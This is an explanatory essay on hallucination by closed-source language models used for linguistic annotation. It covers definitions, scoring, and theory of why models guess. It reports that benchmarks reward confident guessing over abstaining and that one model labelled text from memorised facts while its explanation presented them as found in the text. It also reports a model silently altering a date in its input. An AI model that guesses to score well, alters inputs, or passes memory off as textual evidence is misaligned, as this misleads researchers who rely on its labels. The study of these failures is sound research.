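# Hallucination in closed-source language models used for linguistic annotation: how it arises and what it does to validity

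## What is linguistic annotation, and when is a model's label a hallucination?

Linguistic annotation means recording explicit decisions about pieces of language, for example that a word is a noun, that one clause modifies another, or that a particular "well" opens a turn in a conversation. Linguists who work with corpora (large collections of text) count and compare these decisions to describe how a language works or how it has changed. For a long time they labelled text by hand or used programs designed for a single task, but increasingly they use large language models, often commercial ones such as those behind ChatGPT. These models sometimes return a label, a word or an analysis that neither the text nor the annotation scheme supports, and in the dataset it looks like any other entry. Such output is usually called hallucination, although researchers disagree about what the term should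 cover.

Linguistic annotation can label several features of the invented sentence "Walking home with my friends, I was like, no way." An annotator of word class marks *friends* as a plural common noun and *I* as a first-person singular subject pronoun, which are NN2 and PPIS1 in CLAWS7, a detailed set of tags for English. An annotator of lemmas labels *was* with its dictionary headword, *be*. An annotator of constructions labels "walking home with my friends" as a free adjunct, a clause that has no subject of its own and shares the main clause's subject. An annotator of discourse function labels *like* as a quotative marker because it introduces reported speech or thought.

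A scheme's label set is the set of labels it allows. If the set is closed, the instructions can list every label, whether there are five labels or more than a hundred. They can't do this for an open set, where the answer is a free form such as a lemma or a corrected spelling. Schemes also differ in granularity. A coarse scheme labels a word only as a noun, while a fine one also marks the noun's number and type.

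A human annotator works from written guidelines. When a language model does the annotation, the researcher puts the guidelines in the prompt, the text sent to the model. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, tested 48 models on nine annotation tasks, with English material ranging from Old English homilies to film reviews. For each item, their tool sends the instructions, the target word in its context and any background data the researcher adds, such as the date of the text. The model returns a label, a copy of the target, an estimate of its confidence and, if the researcher wants one, an explanation. It does not remember earlier items. Some prompts were two sentences long, while the one for word classes contained the complete CLAWS tag set and many examples.

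An older tagging program picks from the classes its builders gave it. A language model writes its answer as text, so the answer can be any text unless the researcher adds a check or a restriction.

Many of the models in use are closed-source, meaning that researchers can use them only through the provider's service and the provider withholds the training data and the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) relied on OpenAI's service to annotate the English *consider* construction. Researchers can download, keep and run an open-weight model themselves.

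### Scoring the labels

Researchers measure how well a model annotates by comparing its output with reference labels, often called gold labels, which people have assigned to the same items. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two match. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each label's score combines precision (the share of items given that label that should have it) and recall (the share of items that should have that label that were given it). Accuracy and macro F1 can differ, as they do for letters from 1690 to 1784, on which Tichý and colleagues report a best accuracy of about 97% but a best macro F1 of only about 87%, mainly because so many CLAWS7 tags are rare.

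Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, human or machine, after a correction for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 10% of words as metaphorical and agree on 90% of all words. Chance alone would give them 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

These are measures of agreement. Agreement between repeated labellings shows that a procedure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer again, whereas labels are valid if they measure what the study says they measure. At low randomness settings, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled uses of *like* identically on every run (a kappa of 1), but its labels were still worse than those of less repeatable models. Agreement with a reference doesn't establish validity either, because the reference can be wrong.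 In three places in the Old English data of Tichý and colleagues, the reference lemma for *fet*, "feet", is *fæt*, "vessel", instead of *fot*, "foot", so a model that correctly answers *fot* is marked wrong.

### From contradiction to lack of support

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word hallucination in this field to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers extended it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues helped establish the distinction between intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Once models began to answer questions without any source text, many researchers used the word for any fluent falsehood.

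Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, showed that such definitions work poorly even in a simple case. Suppose a program has to say that a restaurant is Italian and cheap. The output "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" adds a detail, while "a veggie restaurant" adds the same detail and omits both facts. Ji and colleagues' scheme classes both as extrinsic, without distinguishing them. A rival scheme tests whether the output follows from the input and the input from the output. It separates these two outputs, but it does not separate "a veggie restaurant" from "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts the input. Van Deemter combines the two schemes, so that an output can be too weak, too strong, logically independent of its input or in conflict with it. The full analysis applies only where the task is to express everything in the input, and it does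 not cover whether the output is true of the world.

An annotation label adds an analysis to a sentence rather than restating it. That analysis must follow from the sentence and the scheme's definitions.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed meaning. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the HalluLens benchmark calls a hallucination "intrinsic" if the information in the prompt does not support it and "extrinsic" if the training data do not support it. A label that the text neither supports nor contradicts is therefore extrinsic for Ji and colleagues but intrinsic for HalluLens. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates first has to check which definitions each one uses.

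*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 studies, published from 2019 to 2024, in which people judged hallucinations. Five gave no definition. For 11, the surveyors could not tell what the judges had checked the output against. Most of the rest used the source text, and only seven used outside knowledge. Some 24 treated hallucination as a single phenomenon, while 20 divided it into types. One definition reads, in part, "no stuff that is not factual". Schmidtová and colleagues ask authors to state what the output must agree with, whether a hallucination must contradict that standard or only lack support in it, and how many types of error they distinguish.

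For annotation the standard is the text together with the scheme, and lack of support is enough. A hallucinated annotation is then output that presents as found in the text, or as allowed by the scheme, something that is not. It takes three forms:

- An *invented label* does not exist in the scheme or the language. Tichý and colleagues' scheme for *like* has discourse markers, clause-medial and clause-final pragmatic markers, quotatives and a remainder class. A model that answered "clause-initial pragmatic marker" would have produced something that sounds like a member of the set and is not one.
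- An *altered input* is a change to the source text itself. The model returns the sentence with its labels, but a word is missing, new or different.
- An *unsupported label* is one that the scheme permits and for which the text gives no evidence.

A program can find the first by checking a list, if one exists, and the second by comparing two strings. The third looks completely normal and may even be true.

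### True, but not in the text

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) distinguish whether the text supports a label, which they call evidential validity, from whether the label is true of the world. Ordinary scoring conflates the two. Their table has four cells. The examples here all concern the occupation that a text states or implies for the person it names. The garden sentence comes from their experiment, and the others are illustrations.

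| | True of the named person | Not true of the named person |
|---|---|---|
| **The text supports the label** | Valid and accurate. "Sheryl Crow is a singer": *entertainment* | Valid, though at odds with the world. "Sheryl Crow is a plumber": *skilled trade* |
| **The text does not support the label** | Invalid but true: a memory shortcut. "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden": *entertainment* | Invalid and false: a fabrication. The same sentence about the garden: *skilled trade* |

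The awkward case is the lower-left cell, where one commercial model in the experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, labeled the garden sentence *entertainment*. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut, an unsupported label that comes from the model's world knowledge. The correct response was an abstention label, a permitted answer such as "cannot determine" for cases the text leaves open.

A label that the model supplies from memory should be rejected even if it is true, because the variable is a property of the document and such a label changes what is being measured. The effect is uneven, since only names that the model recognises attract these labels. A comparison between texts about famous and obscure people would then show a difference in how much the texts reveal, when part of that difference comes from the model's training. Sparse texts about famous people would look more informative than they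 are. The label may also be wrong, since the person in the text may only share the singer's name.

The same thing can happen with purely linguistic variables. Suppose a linguist asks a model to identify the dialect of a Middle English passage from its spellings, and the model recognises the passage and gives the dialect that modern editors assign to it. The label may well be right, but a study that uses it to correlate spelling with dialect would be counting the editors' opinion as evidence from spelling.

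All annotation draws on knowledge from outside the text. Nobody can assign the Old English form *bocum* to the lemma *boc* without knowing Old English, so the requirement cannot be that a label comes from the text alone. A scheme normally lets annotators use their knowledge of the language and any background data the researcher supplies, but not what they happen to know about the particular person or document. Some schemes allow more. If the task is to work out which public figure a name refers to, the researcher wants annotators to use their knowledge of the world. The kinds of knowledge allowed have to be specified in the guidelines, and often they are not.

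The point also removes a difficulty in Liu and colleagues' general definition of hallucination. They say a model hallucinates when its output implies a claim that is false in a stated "reference world", which may be a document, a database or the real world. A claim that the reference world leaves open counts as unknown, and not automatically as a hallucination. If the garden sentence is the reference world, "Sheryl Crow is an entertainer" is unknown. But in a column for the occupation that the text states or implies, the entry *entertainment* means that the garden sentence states or implies that occupation, which is false.

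### Three neighbouring kinds of error

Some output is wrong, or looks wrong, without being hallucinated. The simplest kind is a formatting failure, where the model gives an acceptable answer in an unusable format. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 32.35% on a task of modernising early spelling, largely because it wrote "normalization" or "no_change" in the field meant for the modern form. In some cases, it gave the expected form only in the explanation.

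Badly formatted labels can be hard to distinguish from invented ones. In *HalluScope* (2026), a language model sorted errors into 12 types, and the researchers then repaired its labels with more than 80 rules. Changing "object" to "Object" only corrects the form, but changing "Entity" to "Object" required somebody to decide what the label meant, because the scheme had no type called "Entity". A reasonable test is to count a label as badly formatted if a rule that ignores meaning can recover the intended type, and as invented otherwise. The same procedure discarded samples labelled "Unknown" or "None", though some of those labels may have been the closest the model came to abstaining.

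A defensible disagreement is a label that differs from the reference label but that a competent linguist could accept. Tichý and colleagues asked models whether certain Old English nouns were singular or plural. Most of the best models' remaining errors involved *to handa*, literally "to hand(s)", in an idiom of possession that does not refer to physical hands. The form *handa* can be singular or plural. The models' explanations supported a dative singular rather than a plural, and the researchers judge this reading sound. Accepting it would raise the top result from about 98% to over 99%. These answers were scored as errors, but they are not hallucinations, because the ending permits the singular reading and the idiom gives a reason for it.

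Misclassification, the remaining neighbour, is a wrong choice among permitted labels that rests on evidence in the text. For example, a model misclassifies a clause-final *like* if it infers a pause from bad punctuation in the transcript and labels the word clause-medial. Gender is harder to categorise. All three models in Wang and Song's study often inferred a person's gender from the first name when the text contained no pronoun. A first name is some evidence, but the prompt allowed only what the text stated or clearly implied, and the researchers scored "cannot determine" as the right answer. They also excluded these labels from their count of memory shortcuts, because an unknown person with the same first name would prompt the same guess. The label is unsupported under their guidelines, but a wrong guess would be a misclassification under guidelines that accept first names as a cue.

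### Is every wrong label a hallucination?

Not everyone accepts that last distinction. Much of the early work on prompted annotation used "hallucination" to mean ordinary false positives. In named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organisations, *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) applied the word to cases where ChatGPT confidently extracted entities from sentences that contained none. *GPT-NER* (2023) wrote of "hallucination or overprediction" and gave the example of GPT-3 marking "Hendrix" as a location, which is a permitted label. *Using an LLM to Tackle Difficult Cases in NER for Nepali Tweets* (2026) described the same behaviour and also addressed it by asking the model to verify each answer, but called it only overprediction.

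The best argument for the broad usage comes from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, meaning one that expresses no uncertainty. Confident errors are dangerous because the reader has no cue to check them. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, even when the model ought to have known. The annotation guidelines of *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) likewise treat a wrong answer with signs of hesitation as an ordinary error. With a closed label set, a confident "noun" for a verb is therefore a hallucination, and the user of the dataset has no warning that the label is wrong.

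Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations into two kinds, using a test that requires no access to the model's internals. An error is a "semantic illusion" if some rewording of the prompt, with no added hints, yields the right answer, and a "confabulation" if no rewording does and the model never expresses uncertainty. The test is practical because it needs reference answers and about ten rewordings, but no judgment about what counts as evidence in a text.

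In Kim and colleagues' own audit, only 35% of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident or plausible error. This definition also has a drawback for annotation, because a bare label cannot express uncertainty. Unless the researcher also asks for a confidence estimate or offers an abstention label, every wrong label counts as confident, and the hallucination rate equals the error rate.

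Liu and colleagues take both positions on whether a wrong label is a hallucination. They treat a fixed reference label as a special case of their framework, which would make a wrong label a false claim and hence a hallucination. But they also write, "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", and reserve the word for errors that imply a mistaken picture of the reference world. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) similarly separates hallucinations from phonetic errors, which have a basis in the sound.

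Tichý and colleagues remark that hallucinations are "relatively easy to avoid with a small tagset". This is true of invented labels, because a model has little reason to go outside a short list and any label that isn't on it is easy to spot. But a model can still choose a listed label that the text doesn't support, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it chose *Entertainment* for the garden sentence.

Evidence is a better criterion than incorrectness for deciding whether an annotation is a hallucination, because of the memory shortcut. If the human annotators also recognised the singer and wrote *entertainment*, the model's label matches the reference and counts as correct, even though the text doesn't support it. Applying the evidence criterion requires someone to read the text and decide what it supports. For example, wrongly labelling "Hendrix" as a location gets the same score in any sentence, but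 it is a misclassification in "we drove through Hendrix's old neighbourhood", where the talk of places might mislead anyone, and an unsupported label in a sentence where nothing suggests a place.

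## Why do language models produce labels they have no basis for?

Developers train a commercial language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination to both stages. It argues that pretraining produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that guessing persists through post-training because most tests reward it. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

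### Generating an answer and judging one

In the mathematical part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so one can use it as a judge by accepting answers with a probability above a cut-off and rejecting the rest. They prove that if this judge makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

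Take all the plausible answers and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data contain only valid answers. To test the judge, draw half the items from the training distribution and half at random from E, and set the cut-off at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

err ≥ 2 × err(IIV) − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err(IIV) is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong (IIV stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the cut-off and their probability in the training distribution. The error rate is therefore at least about twice the misclassification rate, minus two corrections that are often small.

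The factor of two comes from the two ways the judge can fail. It may accept an error, in which case the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. Or it may reject valid answers because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model gives the answers below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. Each valid answer below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones together have at most |V|/|E|, and errors must make up the rest.

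Suppose a model is prompted for the birthday of someone who never appears in its training text, and must give a date. With no information about the date, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

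A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes errors, but it is useless at predicting text, which is what pretraining optimises. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. The training penalty (cross-entropy) grows as the model gives less probability to the text that occurs, and if δ were large, simply scaling some probabilities up or down would reduce the penalty.

### Facts that occur once

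Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a judge can learn to recognise violations, and base models rarely misspell words. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, which occur many times in the training data.

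Facts that occur once matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing from the training data. Corpus linguists use the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, when they use the words that occur once in a corpus to estimate how likely the next word is to be new. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An algorithm has no information about a fact it never saw, so the proof treats the right answer as if it were drawn at random after training. The judge's decision about that fact is therefore right only half the time on average. The full inequality also subtracts a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

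Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and warned that it covered only one statistical source of hallucination. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact occurred in the training data. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The theorem allows this gap because miscalibration also rose. Four small T5 and GPT-2 models, trained on invented biographies, showed the same tendency. In one of them, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model overconfident about them and cut hallucination by roughly 40%.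 The experiments support the direction of the relationship the theory predicts, but they used artificial facts and models that are tiny by present standards.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that, if a base model is well calibrated, one could in principle predict how often it will hallucinate about some type of fact by counting facts in its training data. Linguists can't do this for a closed-source model.

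The singleton rate doesn't explain every hallucination. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, yet books and articles tend to be mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be a poor model, their second major source of error, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their main example of a poor model matters to linguists.

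### Chunks instead of letters

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into chunks, or tokens, and replaces each with a number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. The cuts differ between models. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokeniser cuts *antidisestablishmentarianism* into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's cut it into five.

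Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which the model receives as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Smaller models do badly even on easy versions of the task. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open-weight models gave letter counts in the right format but with hardly any basis in the word. Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed number, typically "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the options.

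*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) provides better evidence that tokens are part of the cause. The researchers added spelling information to the numbers that represent each token, and small models trained this way improved on both spelling tasks and standard benchmarks. Letting a model reason at length also helps, but not always. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks below the level of the token, lists "overthinking" alongside errors caused by tokenisation: reasoning models sometimes repeat the same points or complicate an easy problem.

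The annotation tasks most at risk are probably those where the answer is itself a string of letters, such as a lemma, a normalised spelling or a division into morphemes. Token boundaries don't always fall between morphemes. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes tokenisers that divide *repaid* into *re* and *paid*, as a morphologist might, and models that recut *Dorm* + *er* into the morphologically unacceptable *D* + *orm* + *er*. It also describes models that, when replacing a word, produced the same word split into different tokens and apparently treated it as new content.

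Unusual spelling can make this problem worse. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on various tasks when the tokeniser kept every input word whole. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers which normally keep words whole are more vulnerable to typing errors, because one changed letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. An early modern spelling such as *vertue* for *virtue* may well have the same effect, so a historical corpus would give the model less familiar input than a modern one, even where the words are the same.

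### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The bounds concern base models, whereas linguists annotate with models that have been through post-training. Kalai and colleagues accept this, heading one paragraph "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Their inequality implies only that a model without errors must be badly calibrated in their sense, which is not a defect in an assistant. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

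Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom abstain because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score is 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point. However unsure the model is, some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

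A penalty for errors changes this. Let t be the confidence above which a model should answer. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2), and a guess at 30% confidence expects 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points.

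| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scoring guide could still rank an honest abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to choose a version that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second incentive. Much post-training relies on a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, and people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

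Ranking models by accuracy can mislead, because a model can score higher while also giving many more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the remaining 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to 63.2%.

The *Nature* version proposes "open rubrics", in which each question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. When the questions stated that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. The stated scoring rule therefore accounted for much of the difference between cautious and reckless answering.

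Kalai and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a safeguard in which each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy (from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every model's score (from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5), and it also helped at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of zero, the researchers instead prompted each model to pick the better of its two answers, which helped slightly. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, because they guessed too often even though the prompt stated the penalty, and they would have done better to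 abstain on every question.

This experiment shows which kind of grading would favour a safer model. It doesn't show that benchmarks made current models guess, which remains a plausible argument about how companies choose between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that rewards matter. It gave models some reward during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

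### Answering or abstaining, inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found that ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters have an internal signal that an answer is missing. This counts against the explanation that models guess because they lack such a signal. The study used both answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer. Those questions resemble annotation tasks, where the text may not settle the label.

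Just before each model wrote its first word, researchers compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention such as "Insufficient evidence". The higher score matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The gap between the scores also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one question of each kind was compared, the gap favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

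The researchers attached an adjustable switch to each component of the models and used an optimisation procedure to find which components affected the decision to answer or abstain. Typically about 5% did. Those that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying the abstaining components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the activity of these components as input was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models themselves at deciding whether to answer.

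When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favoured answering, far more decisions changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way round (3.4%). They conclude that these components, besides promoting answering, help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, and outside researchers can't repeat it on a closed-source model because it requires access to the model's weights.

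### From exam questions to annotation

This work concerns questions and factual statements, so applying it to linguistic annotation is an inference. The inference is most convincing for labels that resemble facts that appear only once in the training data. That data contains countless plural nouns, but it may contain a rare CLAWS7 tag, or the gloss of a particle in a little-documented language, in only one or two places. Partial knowledge may also be riskier than none. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can say that it doesn't know, whereas a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence.

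A project's own codebook is an extreme case, because its conventions may not occur anywhere in the training data. For example, each project must partly decide for itself whether *handa* in the Old English idiom *to handa* counts as singular or plural. The model can apply the rule if the prompt states it, but otherwise the expected label is nearly as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues' formal theory doesn't cover this case, because it excludes errors that depend on something the user meant but didn't write.

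The comparison with birthdays is weaker when the prompt contains full definitions and the text contains the evidence. The model then has to apply a rule to a sentence, and a count of facts in the training data is a poor predictor of how well it will do this. The singleton rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the hallucination rate in annotation. Unlike open questions, closed label sets also have few possible wrong answers, a case that Kalai and colleagues treat in a separate theorem on multiple choice.

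The argument about grading applies more easily to annotation. A prompt that demands one label for every item is like an exam that doesn't allow blank answers. A model that is 30% sure of its best label will return that label. Linguists often choose between models by accuracy against reference labels, which counts an abstention as an error unless the reference also abstains. A model like o4-mini beats a more cautious one on that measure. Adding an abstention label or a stated penalty to the prompt changes the incentives, though the negative scores in the *Nature* experiment suggest that models may not respond enough.

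The singleton rate doesn't explain the memory shortcut. When GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the sentence about Sheryl Crow's garden *entertainment*, it was using a fact that must occur many times in its training data. The label was also true, so it wouldn't count as an error under a theory that defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The incentive to answer fits this case better, because the same response would earn credit on a test of general knowledge and is wrong here only because the model was told to rely on the text.

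## What does a model do when the text does not contain the answer?

Wang and Song built thousands of short texts, including the garden sentence about Sheryl Crow, to find out when a model labels from memory. This is hard to see in ordinary data because a text about a singer usually mentions singing, so memory and evidence lead to the same label. To separate the two, Wang and Song used texts that contradicted the known facts about a person and texts that left those facts out.

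### The same text under different names

The study used 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia, mostly from film and television, sport, music and politics. Each person's occupation, age, country of residence and gender came from Wikidata, a public database. These facts gave the "memory labels", which a model could supply without reading the text. The possible labels were 16 occupations, six countries, five age brackets and four genders, plus "cannot determine" for each field.

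Each public figure had up to four control names. One kept the first name, one kept the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was a synthetic name matched for region and gender. The real name and its controls appeared in otherwise identical texts. If a model answers *entertainment* for "Sheryl Crow" but abstains when a synthetic name replaces hers, the name must account for the difference.

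The texts came in four versions. The first explicitly contradicted the facts, for example by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. The second only implied the same false details, by saying that the person was born in 1968 and fixes leaking pipes. The third agreed with the facts, and the fourth mentioned only something irrelevant, such as joining a choir. The prompt told the model to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to choose "cannot determine" otherwise.

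Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each received 121,594 different prompts in October 2026. Wang and Song explored the results for 300 of the 995 groups, fixed ten predictions per model and the method of analysis, and then tested the predictions once on the remaining 695. They count 29 of the 30 predictions as confirmed, which is a little generous because ten predicted that Claude would show no effect, and failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The main findings about GPT-5.6 Luna are much more secure, because the effects were similar in size in both sets. The percentages below are for all 995 groups.

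### When the text contradicts memory

All three models had memorised facts about the public figures that could have caused errors. Given only the names, they recognised between 93% and 99% of the figures and gave the right occupation for more than 91% of those they recognised. Yet when the text contradicted these facts, no model gave a memorised label, even where the text only implied the new facts. Claude got about 6% of the implied occupations wrong, but none of these errors matched the memorised occupation.

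Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found something similar in a different task. They asked nine open-weight models to turn short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. They had falsified some lists by swapping in other real names, places and dates. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithful it was to its list. False facts lowered the average score by only 0.049.

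One possible reason is that the models failed to detect the falsehoods. Even the best model correctly classified lists as true, false or fictional only 54% of the time, against about 33% for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores by how each model had classified the list. Large models scored 4.94 on lists they classified as true and 4.92 on lists they classified as false. Medium-sized models did slightly better on lists they classified as false, and only the small models did clearly worse (3.44 against 3.88). There were still individual failures. Despite an instruction to preserve every date, Llama 4 Scout changed a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain to 1620, the correct year, which would count as altering the input in an annotation project.

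The choice of judge mattered more than the falsehoods. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same sentences, the penalty for false facts grew to 0.177. On fresh examples, its scores agreed with human scores much less than Kimi's did (a weighted kappa of 0.35 against 0.71). A linguist who uses one model to check another's annotations could easily mistake the checker's bias for an error in the labels.

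In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed and then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with those beliefs. Disagreement hardly affected performance on tasks that only required copying a sentence from the passage, but it lowered accuracy on questions that required some inference, even though the researchers had instructed the model to ignore its own beliefs. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower on implausible contradictory passages than on passages it agreed with.

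Part of the explanation may be that labelling a "58-year-old plumber" as *skilled trade* is close to copying. The texts also differ in whether they contradict what a model has learned. A text about a plumber called Sheryl Crow is compatible with facts about the singer, since two people can share a name. But one of Sun and colleagues' implausible passages attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party, and it cannot be read as describing a different Phobos. Wang and Song's zero may therefore show that models readily follow a text about a namesake, but it is weaker evidence that they will follow a text that contradicts what they have learned.

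### When the text is silent

When the texts omitted the facts, the result changed for one model. For public figures, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time, the remembered age bracket 14.9% of the time, and the remembered country 6.8% of the time. It never did so for synthetic names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained every time on all three fields.

The control names show that the model had to recognise the particular person to produce an unsupported label. Names that shared only a first name or surname with a public figure produced no such labels, and near-miss spellings produced them in about 1% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna also gave no occupations from memory for the 14 figures it had failed to recognise, though this is a small sample.

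In the Sheryl Crow case, the text mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden, yet GPT-5.6 Luna gave the label *entertainment* with the explanation that "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer". Because the explanation leaves out who identified her as one, a fact from the model's memory reads like a finding from the text, and a researcher who looked the singer up would find the label confirmed.

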